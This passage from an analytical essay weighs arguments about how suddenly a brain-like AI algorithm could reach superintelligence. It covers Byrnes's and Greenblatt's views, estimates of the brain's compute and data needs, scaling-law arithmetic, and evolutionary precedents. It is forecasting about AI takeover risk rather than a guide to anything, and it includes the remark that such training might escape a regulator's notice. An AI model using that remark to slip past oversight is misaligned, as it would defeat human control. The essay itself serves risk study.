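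Commenters objected that bits don't measure importance. A model may need as many bits to store the name of a Norwegian bakery's best pastry as to store a better way of reasoning, but the way of reasoning is far more useful. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is also worthless for most jobs, while one that succeeds nine times in ten can be sold. Byrnes accepts this and says that companies use reinforcement learning because it works. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length.

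Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than select among a model's existing abilities. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that after long enough training, models solved some problems that the original models never solved, however many attempts they made. Byrnes suspects that these problems just have many steps. If a model has a 10% chance of taking the right step and needs 20 right steps in a row, it will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the chance per step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time without learning any new kind of step.

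The explanation is plausible, but if choosing better among familiar steps can turn a hopeless task into one that succeeds a third of the time, then a model confined to familiar steps can still accomplish a great deal. Much of engineering and mathematics consists of long chains of such steps. Even if nearly all of an LLM's ability comes from imitation, it doesn't follow that the model must stop at the human level.

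Byrnes answers that LLMs have not yet built up large new bodies of thought. He says mathematicians can usually follow an LLM's proof with concepts they already have. He contrasts this with the two centuries in which people went from elementary number theory to the Langlands program, a web of conjectures connecting distant parts of mathematics. A teenager who spent years learning that material would write notes that her younger self could not understand. After reinforcement learning, LLMs still write out their reasoning mostly in ordinary language, so he infers that the training has transformed their thinking far less than those years of study would transform the teenager's. One commenter doubted this inference because human experts also reach insights in ways that are hard to express, then put them into ordinary words.

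In an interview early in 2026, Byrnes used a thought experiment to illustrate the limit he has in mind. Millions of LLMs are sealed in a data centre for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human text. He doubts that they would keep inventing new fields and building on them, as humanity has done with no outside teacher. An LLM can hold a new idea in its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, but its adjustable numbers stay the same. A new field of science, with concepts that build on one another, would eventually outgrow the window.

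Developers could try to get around this by training the next model on the current one's results. A million copies might each work for a week, and their results would go into the next model's training data. Byrnes expects this to fail over time because the models would also learn their own mistakes, reason from them, and make more. But developers can first run the software, check the proof or carry out the experiment, and keep only the results that pass. This should work best where checking is easy, as it is in much of AI research. Byrnes's objection is stronger for subjects where only good judgement separates a real insight from a plausible error.

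He has changed his mind on some of this. He used to say that LLMs would plateau, but now calls that the wrong word, since they may keep improving in many ways while always lacking the ability to work things out over long periods. He also admitted in the interview that he would probably not have predicted how capable LLMs had become by then. In 2025 he had expected them to remain research aids, like search engines or programming tools. He remains confident that no LLM will invent centuries' worth of science and colonise the galaxy, but only leans towards thinking that LLMs could not wipe out humanity.

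These revisions make the premise harder to test, because people could check whether an AI had built a billion-dollar company alone but can't run an experiment that seals a data centre for a thousand years. Byrnes acknowledges that he finds it hard to turn the supposed limit into predictions about what future LLMs won't be able to do.

### Why early versions might look unimpressive

Human text gives LLMs a head start, but Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to do without it. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, whereas an LLM effectively learns to repeat the sentence in similar situations. Children who grew up without a grammatical language have created one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but an LLM trained on text without grammar would not start producing grammatical sentences.

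A brain-like AI would therefore have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go. Few people would notice it until it did something LLMs can't. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to superintelligence would probably also prevent a system from using language well and doing original work, so a system good enough to impress anyone would have few obstacles left.

Part of this is true by definition. Byrnes measures the time to superintelligence from the point when the new AI first outdoes LLMs at something important, so the better LLMs become, the later that point comes and the less the new AI has left to improve. If LLMs in 2035 can do most of what scientists do, an AI that clearly surpasses those LLMs will already be close to superintelligence. But by the time it arrives, LLMs will have made the world quite different from today's.

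Greenblatt's main objection is that a weaker, more expensive version usually comes first, so someone will have a crude approximation of the brain's algorithm before anyone has the efficient form. Developers could combine this approximation with an LLM, or train it on human text as well as by trial and reward, and get something useful much sooner. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, someone would use a far bigger cluster of chips to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

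Byrnes replied that imitation would interfere with learning. If a surgeon could install a module in Alice's brain that made her repeat whatever Bob had said in the same situation, she would probably learn more slowly. Being able to predict what Bob would say helps her, but that is different from saying it herself. He concluded that a mixture of the two methods would be no better than an LLM, and so would not count as an early version of the new AI.

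Greenblatt answered that people do learn a great deal from others' behaviour, whatever one calls it. It also doesn't matter whether the brain's own algorithm imitates, since developers need only find some way to use human data. His argument seems stronger. Byrnes describes one crude way of combining the methods and gives a good reason it would fail, but AI companies would try hundreds of ways, and a hybrid only slightly better than existing LLMs would be worth selling.

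Byrnes also compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the future algorithm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that this comparison suggests a rather different scenario from the one in the post. In this scenario, LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using enormous computing resources.

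Another commenter argued from evolution that early versions would be useful. Natural selection only keeps changes that help at the time, so the human brain must have accumulated many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, and a partial copy of its algorithm should be useful too. But engineers might not rediscover the parts in the order in which they evolved. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place, even though cruder steam engines had worked for a century before the modern one. Byrnes adds that even a working partial version would probably do nothing that LLMs couldn't do already.

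### Thirty person-years or fewer

Byrnes contrasts his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years with *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, which he reads as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress. He argues that a smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets an AI become impressive but then keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and he can't think of one. Developers could add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies that share what they learn. If the developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become much more useful once someone understood the overall design. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang".

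His calendar estimate also depends on how long each version takes to train. A child needs decades to become a capable adult, but Byrnes expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, because developers could speed up the learning and spread it over many chips. He doesn't rule out a system going from unimpressive to superintelligent in a single run. Such a system might still know nothing about a subject such as cryptocurrency when first asked, but after a day spent on the equivalent of months or years of study, it might understand the subject better than any human expert.

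The commenter who raised evolution also suggested that the brain's design might combine 20 innovations, each hard to find. A system with only some of them might be an AGI that is very expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. Suppose the first impressive system needs 15 of the 20, and each of the rest takes a team of 30 people a year to find. The last five would then take 150 person-years, five times Byrnes's upper estimate, and five calendar years if the team had to find them one after another. Nothing known about the cortex rules out such a bottleneck.

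The history of LLMs gives some idea of how many successive improvements to expect. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes describes two schools of thought. The first, which he associates with Christiano, holds that researchers who try a method quickly get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. Christiano once guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given everything from 2017 except its AI research, could almost match the AI of 2017 in three years. The second school expects thousands of person-years of small discoveries that multiply into huge gains.

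Published growth rates seem to support the second school. By one widely used estimate, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every eight months, which would make training about 1,400 times as efficient over seven years. Byrnes thinks this figure is misleading. Apart from the Transformer, he credits improvements in the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a single invention can look like continuing progress as developers build bigger models. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports this part of his case. Most of the innovations its researchers tested had small effects, totalling less than a tenfold gain, and most of the improvement came from innovations whose benefits grow with compute.

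Better data explain much of the rest, according to Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, an essay that draws on experience more than on detailed measurements. Byrnes illustrates the mixture with nanochat, a small model that matched a 2019 model, GPT-2, for about $73 of computing instead of $43,000. He suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Rough factor |
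|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

Other evidence points to faster progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* predicts that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability will fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an uncertainty range of 2-fold to 200-fold. This measures something different from Byrnes's 10-fold figure, since a developer who is catching up can use better data and learn from other companies' models. Commenters also objected that the MIT study had tested only a handful of innovations, all from before late 2023, and only on small models. After reading such comments, Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5-fold to 10-fold.

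He argues that a brain-like AI would improve even faster than LLMs have, because it would not depend on huge collections of data and because cheap training would let researchers test ideas much faster. Even if he is right about LLMs, these are assumptions about an algorithm that nobody has found. The record of LLMs weakens one argument for expecting long, slow progress, but it can't establish that 30 person-years would be enough.

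Greenblatt thinks efficiency would be the bottleneck. To match top experts, an early version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, though it would already surpass them at some tasks. Making it more efficient would take time. Byrnes guesses that an efficient version could train on a single gaming chip. If so, a version a thousand times less efficient would need about a thousand such chips, which any large AI company could afford. The first impressive system would then probably appear at a well-funded company, and the world would have some warning.

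Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with few chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. He gave about 10% to a broader possibility, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Byrnes's scenario falls between the two, since it allows up to two years to get from an unimpressive system to superintelligence.

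### A leap without self-improvement

In Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments, the AI becomes superintelligent by improving its own design. Byrnes expects the leap even if the AI never improves its own design. He explains the difference using Bostrom's idea that the speed of progress depends on effort relative to difficulty. People who expect an explosion from LLMs usually assume that each improvement is harder than the last, but that millions of AI researchers will add effort faster than the difficulty rises. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once someone has the right algorithm, so a few dozen human researchers would be enough.

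He grants that a brain-like AGI could do excellent AI research, and that this might make takeoff even shorter. But an AI that can invent better learning algorithms must already be able to figure out difficult things in unfamiliar subjects, and he thinks the same ability would make it formidable at nearly everything else. The critical step would therefore happen before the AI could redesign itself.

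This route to superintelligence would be unusual because human researchers could cause the entire rapid rise, so it would not be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. An intelligence explosion might still follow once the new systems began doing AI research. Evidence that self-improvement quickly runs into diminishing returns would therefore do little to rule out Byrnes's leap, although those diminishing returns would limit later progress.

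Another objection, from some people who expect LLMs to automate AI research, is that LLMs will discover the new algorithm themselves, so its arrival will be one more step in a continuous process. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will get that good, and if they do, he is still mainly concerned with what happens after the discovery.

His doubt looks weaker than it did in 2025, given what AI has since achieved in mathematics. The other reply holds up better. A thousand AI researchers, each working at the speed of one person, could do 30 person-years of work in 11 days. AI researchers might make progress more gradual before the discovery and more abrupt after it. But by the time AI could make such a discovery, it would already have transformed research and given people more reason to prepare, which supports the critics.

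### The premises that carry the conclusion

Even if Byrnes is right about both the cortex and LLMs, the leap might not happen. A brain-like algorithm might exist and eventually surpass LLMs, but only after 20 years of products that were each a little better than the last. His argument for a sudden leap depends on the claims that early versions will seem irrelevant and that very little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence. Both claims rest mainly on the idea that the algorithm has a simple core that does almost nothing until it is nearly complete. Although the human brain is good evidence that general intelligence is possible, it gives us little evidence about how well an unfinished copy would work.

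If LLMs do not have a ceiling, they may become superintelligent before anyone finds the brain's algorithm, or may transform the economy and AI research so much that the new algorithm is no longer a surprise. The two-year limit adds little to the argument, because it follows from the small amount of research as long as training runs are short. The amount of computing a brain-like system requires determines whether they would be short and whether a crude early version would need one chip or a hundred thousand.

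## How much computing and data a brain-like system would need

Researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match everything a brain can do, given the right software. They can't count the brain's own floating-point operations (FLOP), because a brain doesn't do arithmetic on stored numbers as a chip does. Much of the debate starts from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks it would take to build a bridge that does the job of a steel one. A builder may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer.

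### Estimating the brain's processing

Carlsmith's preferred method follows the signals between neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it slightly changes how likely the next neuron is to fire, and a computer can imitate that effect with a few steps of arithmetic. His shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the numbers to multiply:

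| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second through each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP to imitate each spike's effect | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The high figure of 100 FLOP per spike allows for complications in how a neuron combines its inputs. Carlsmith thinks the total probably covers learning too, partly because some of the processes involved are slow, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. He expects other mechanisms, such as chemical signals that spread through brain tissue, to add little, because most are slower or less precise than spikes.

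The true figure could lie outside this range. Beniaguev and colleagues used a deep neural network to imitate one detailed model of a neuron, and imitating a whole brain this way might take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a computer may not have to imitate each one. Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower numbers more convincing.

Another method scales up from a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations per second could do the work of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether you compare weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, and recent neural networks that predict its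 output suggest 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight.

Landauer's principle gives a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP per second to match the brain below 10%. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough.

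These are guesses about the brain, which nobody understands well. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, but those methods failed to explain how it processed information.

Byrnes thinks even 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues for 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He would then divide by something like 100, because programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The principle is sound, but Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the figure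 of 100.

He settled on 10¹⁴ as a generous upper limit, which is about what an RTX 4090 gaming chip can do. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer could run a human-level AGI at human speed a few years after researchers learned how to build such an AGI.

The claim is weaker on memory. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, several times what a gaming chip holds, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An AI that needed a separate stored number for every synapse would require tens of terabytes or more. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell therefore expects training to take about a thousand chips, even though far fewer could do the arithmetic.

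### A lifetime of computing

A person reaches adulthood after 18 years, or about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure, the brain's processing over that time comes to

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Developers have used far more than this to train LLMs. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimate of any model in Epoch AI's database.

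| | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 18 years of a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | 1/28 |
| Human brain, 18 years at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 (trained mostly in 2022) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1,650 |

The figure for Astra is an estimate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer doesn't publish a total, Epoch AI can estimate it from the chips and how they were used. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest, so Astra may not hold the record. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

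Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives lifetime totals of 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all below Astra's. A lifetime's computation would be out of reach only near his extreme figure of 10²¹ FLOP per second, where the total is about 600 times Astra's. The totals exclude any computing needed to reproduce what evolution contributed, and applying them to an AI means assuming that it would learn as much from each FLOP as a brain does.

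GPT-4's training used 35 times the central figure, yet GPT-4 did not learn as a brain does. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, had already questioned whether a human lifetime of computing would be enough. If it were, a company might have trained a transformative AI in 2019, when DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* replies that the brain uses a fundamentally different learning algorithm, so existing neural networks are no guide to what that algorithm would need. The reply is consistent, but it means that the lifetime calculation can only show how much computing might be enough once someone has the algorithm.

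Byrnes's guess is lower than the central estimate. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a brain-like AI could learn to do what people do with a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's total is 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 18 years, this would be 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is within Carlsmith's range but near the low end.

Training on one gaming chip running constantly at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or a little over six years. Byrnes wrote that it might take "many months", which would require several times less computing than his thousandfold claim implies. But he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a common type of data-centre chip. An H100 can theoretically do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on low-precision arithmetic, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, ten H100s would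 finish in about two months, and around forty could finish in the two weeks he estimated.

All these times assume that the work divides neatly among the chips and that memory doesn't slow them down. A system that had to learn by acting in the physical world could also take much longer, because robots can't practise thousands of times faster than people. Even so, if the guess is too low by a factor of a hundred, a thousand data-centre chips could still finish in two months. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but an AI company easily could, and a regulator might not notice.

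### The gap in data

People learn from far fewer words than LLMs do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supposes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading LLMs train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 50,000 times the person's total at 10 trillion tokens and a million times at 200 trillion.

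The raw ratio overstates the difference in learning ability, since an LLM learns far more facts than any person knows. But Patel points out that LLMs need a great deal of data even to learn one more skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading guides for a single type of office work, and a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice.

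*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay from the same month, argues that most such gaps come from unfair comparisons. It responds to Byrnes and to Yarrow Bouchard, who takes the gap as a sign that AGI is far away. It first argues that people bring a lifetime of knowledge to any new task. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours already knows how objects move and what a pedestrian is likely to do.

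Dubey and colleagues showed how much this knowledge matters in a 2018 experiment that removed the cues people rely on from a simple platform game. Some versions replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, used background patterns to hide which surfaces and ladders a player could use, or turned the whole game on its side so that things fell sideways. Most of these changes slowed people down. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects together, players explored almost at random and took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. In a smaller related game, an AI that learned by trial and reward did about as well with most of the cues as without them, because it had never used them.

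So people learn a new game quickly in large part because of what they already know. The experiment doesn't explain how they first learned it from so little data. Patel concludes that evolution mostly set up the learning process and its goals, and that the brain learns the rest within a lifetime. Patel's evidence is that the whole human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, while a leading LLM takes up terabytes.

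Byrnes proposed a fairer test in a comment on the essay. Developers could let an AI explore virtual worlds, read books and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years, then give it 30 hours in a car. He argued that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person, because otherwise someone would have done it already. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program, with about two years of varied driving experience, could match a human driver.

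That program, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of each game and uses it to look ahead before moving. It also revisits old moves as its model improves, so it learns more from each one. Wang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play for each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its average was 2.43.

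Results varied widely around the average. The program beat the human score on 15 games, and in Asterix it scored 62,000 against the human's 8,500. But in Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning any points, it scored 100 against about 70,000. Learning a small, predictable game quickly is also much easier than learning a profession.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, applied a similar idea to Minecraft, a more open game in which players gather materials and build things. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a model of the game on 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Their agent then practised entirely inside that model and became the first to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone, a task that requires thousands of decisions in a row. It did much better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. The model also learned most of what it needed about the effects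 of actions when only 100 of the hours included the players' keyboard and mouse inputs. Dreamer 4 only narrows the gap, though, because 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time play.

Sensory experience might make up some of the difference. By the essay's calculation, a child's eyes have sent the brain perhaps 15 times as much information by age 12 as a leading text collection contains. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that most of this is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. People born blind also miss nearly all of it, yet they are about as intelligent as everyone else. Vision clearly teaches people a lot, but the amount of raw visual data can't be what makes them good learners.

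### How far a larger model could close it

Another possible explanation for the brain's efficient learning is its size. Larger models generally learn more from each piece of data. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while leading LLMs probably have 5 to 10 trillion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Tesla's onboard driving computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, which may help explain why its software needs so many miles of training. It is unclear whether a model as large as a brain would learn as efficiently as one.

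Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It describes a model's average error in predicting text, called its loss:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the extra error from too small a model, and the last is the extra error from too little data. The researchers estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

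Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer has found the best split when a small shift from data to size no longer helps. Making N 1% larger reduces the size term by α% of its value, and making D 1% smaller increases the data term by β% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel:

α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ

The size term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term would vanish, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss. Because that term varies as 1/Dᵝ, the developer could divide the data by

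(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. The saving depends on how the original model's training computation was split between model size and text, but not on A, B or the model's size. Many developers train smaller models on more text than the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model was trained on ten times the recommended text for its size, an infinitely large model would match it with about 29 times less text. Both savings are far smaller than a gap of 50,000-fold or more.

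The same law implies that an LLM with as many parameters as a brain has synapses, trained on 200 million tokens, should predict text only about as well as a 70-million-parameter model trained on 1.7 billion tokens. Even the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, had more than 70 million parameters.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people learn efficiently just because their brains are like enormous LLMs. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to one family of models, all far smaller than a brain, which read each text about once. Another training method could follow a different curve. *Catapulting* suggests training extremely large models on small, varied collections of text, with unusually large adjustments at each step. Such a model might perform badly for most of its training and then suddenly begin to generalise as people do. This is speculation, although a company with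 enough chips could test it. The law also describes only how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to whether it can learn a new job.

### Why learning from less data can cost more compute

With present methods, developers can save data by making models larger, but the compute rises steeply. The Chinchilla law implies these costs for the same loss, starting from the best split:

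| Data needed | Size of model | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1/5 | 32 times | 6 times |
| 1/8 | 12,000 times | 1,500 times |

Methods that get more out of the same data need extra computing. EfficientZero V2 searches through possible futures and trains repeatedly on old moves, while Dreamer 4 has to generate the simulated games it trains on. Text models can also get more out of the same data. Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training collection, then added them to the collection. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. But before the main training, they had to find related documents, train the writing model and run it.

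Some improvements save both data and compute. Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations, which contained no language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. *Dissolving* predicts that such easy gains will run out, and that developers will then need more compute to reduce data further. It concludes that training an AGI would probably take at least a thousand times the computing that the best consumer chip could supply.

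Byrnes objects that these comparisons leave out imagined experience. If a program plays 100 real games and then simulates 40 million more, he thinks the 40 million should count too. A person has to stop paying attention to the world for a moment to replay a memory, so imagined experience also takes up part of a human lifetime. The brain is also evidence against the claim that learning from little data must take a lot of compute. A person learns from little data and, if Carlsmith's central estimate is right, uses less compute than developers needed for GPT-4.

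The trade-off is therefore good evidence about how much computing and data present methods and their likely successors will need, but it can't rule out an algorithm that needs less of both. Byrnes says that his low estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain seems to do, and much less on how little data it needs. A discovery that each neuron does complicated calculations would weaken his estimate more than another success at Atari that took a lot of computing.

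### Room above the human level

The owner of a system that matched one brain could run many copies of it. For example, if OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra over 100 days, the chips it used must have sustained about 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, those chips could run about 100,000 copies at human speed, provided they had enough memory.

The owner might instead run fewer copies faster. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can carry out a billion sequential steps in that time. Yudkowsky argued that this should let a good designer build general intelligence with fewer total operations than the brain uses. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell replies that a chip working one step at a time would waste most of its nearly 100 billion transistors, and that the efficient designs are highly parallel, like brains. His reply weakens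 Yudkowsky's argument, but a parallel system could still run much faster than a brain with enough hardware.

A larger system might also be more intelligent, though nobody knows by how much. In his reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt expected each tenfold increase in compute to add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability once AI matches the best people. A thousand times the compute would then add about 3.6 standard deviations, roughly the gap between an average person and the most able person in 6,000.

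Cannell argues that a designer couldn't greatly improve the brain's energy efficiency without making the brain worse in some other important way. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require. Cannell accepts that this limit is far away but says practical machines can't get near it. If the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second on 10 watts, each signal uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A millionth of that would be too little energy for ordinary circuits to work reliably. Reversible computers avoid erasing information and could in theory use less energy, but he expects them to be bulky, slow or easily disturbed.

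This is a reasonable argument against a tiny superintelligent machine that runs on almost no power, but it doesn't limit how intelligent a large machine could be. A brain has to fit inside a skull, whereas a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Its chips could be far less efficient than neurons and still do far more computation in total than one brain.

Cannell also doubts that software can suddenly become many times more efficient, because evolution repeatedly found similar solutions in distantly related animals, and AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Astra's training used about nine times the upper figure, so even by Cannell's estimate, computing is no longer the limit. If he is right about efficiency, progress far beyond the human level would depend mostly on adding chips,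 which is slow. But Byrnes expects that when the right algorithm arrives, there will already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems, which could start work without being more efficient than the brain.

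## Sudden jumps in evolution, technology and game-playing programs

Even with enough chips, a new learning algorithm would cause a leap only if it took AI far beyond the best systems already in use. Nobody can test that in advance, so both sides argue from precedents. People who expect a leap point to human evolution, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Those who expect continuous progress point to most other technologies, and to the decades that chess and Go programs took to overtake the best human players.

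### Humans and chimpanzees

The human and chimpanzee lines separated only several million years ago, and the two brains still look much alike. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from this resemblance in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both brains have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra part for engineering. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex. They grew to that size gradually, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold where a little more of the same ingredients makes an enormous difference, and that AI could probably cross one too.

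Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the threshold lies. Our ancestors may have crossed it when they began to communicate well, when they grasped abstract ideas, or when many abilities had all become good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language may not be a threshold for AI, since AI systems have had some language ability from the start. Size alone doesn't seem to explain it either. GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and was much more capable, but the gap between them was smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

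Christiano replies that natural selection did not select for technological ability. It favors traits for their immediate benefits rather than their benefits to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI companies judge their systems by how useful they are, so they should find such changes early and get the benefit in small steps.

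Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examines this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* by asking why no other animal has developed culture close to the human level. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is Christiano's, that selection didn't directly favour it. He gives a 40% chance that culture isn't very useful until a species is already clever and sociable, and a 15% chance that it is too complex for other animals to evolve. If either of the last two explanations is right, progress might be abrupt even for a designer who aimed at culture from the beginning.

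Copying a skill could abruptly become more useful as accuracy improves. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill passes through an average of p/(1 − p) learners before someone gets it wrong. That is 9 learners at 90% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Accuracy rises by only a tenth over this range, but the skill lasts about eleven times as long, which leaves far more time for someone to improve it.

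Ngo also doubts that people notice every simple improvement. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. A commenter answered that designers' goals matter more than their skill, so even clumsy designers would make continuous progress if they kept selecting for usefulness. This argument works for ideas that help a little at first, but not for an algorithm that does nothing useful until it is nearly complete, which is what Byrnes expects. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and Christiano still gave one about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

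Another explanation attributes most of the gap to accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees come close to small children on tests of working memory and physical understanding, but are far worse at learning by imitation. People also lived as hunter-gatherers for more than 100,000 years before anyone farmed. On this account, evolution mainly improved how much one generation could learn from the last, and knowledge then built up until people could make rockets. LLMs have learned from this accumulated knowledge since their first training run, so they have already had much of the benefit. Pope also argues, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, that we can't infer a sudden leap in AI from human history.

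The cultural explanation makes the chimpanzee comparison much weaker evidence for a leap, but it is still some evidence. If the LLMs in Byrnes's sealed data centre couldn't keep adding to human knowledge, they would have received human culture without the ability that created it. Unlike our ancestors, who started from stone tools, an AI with that ability could start from everything people have written.

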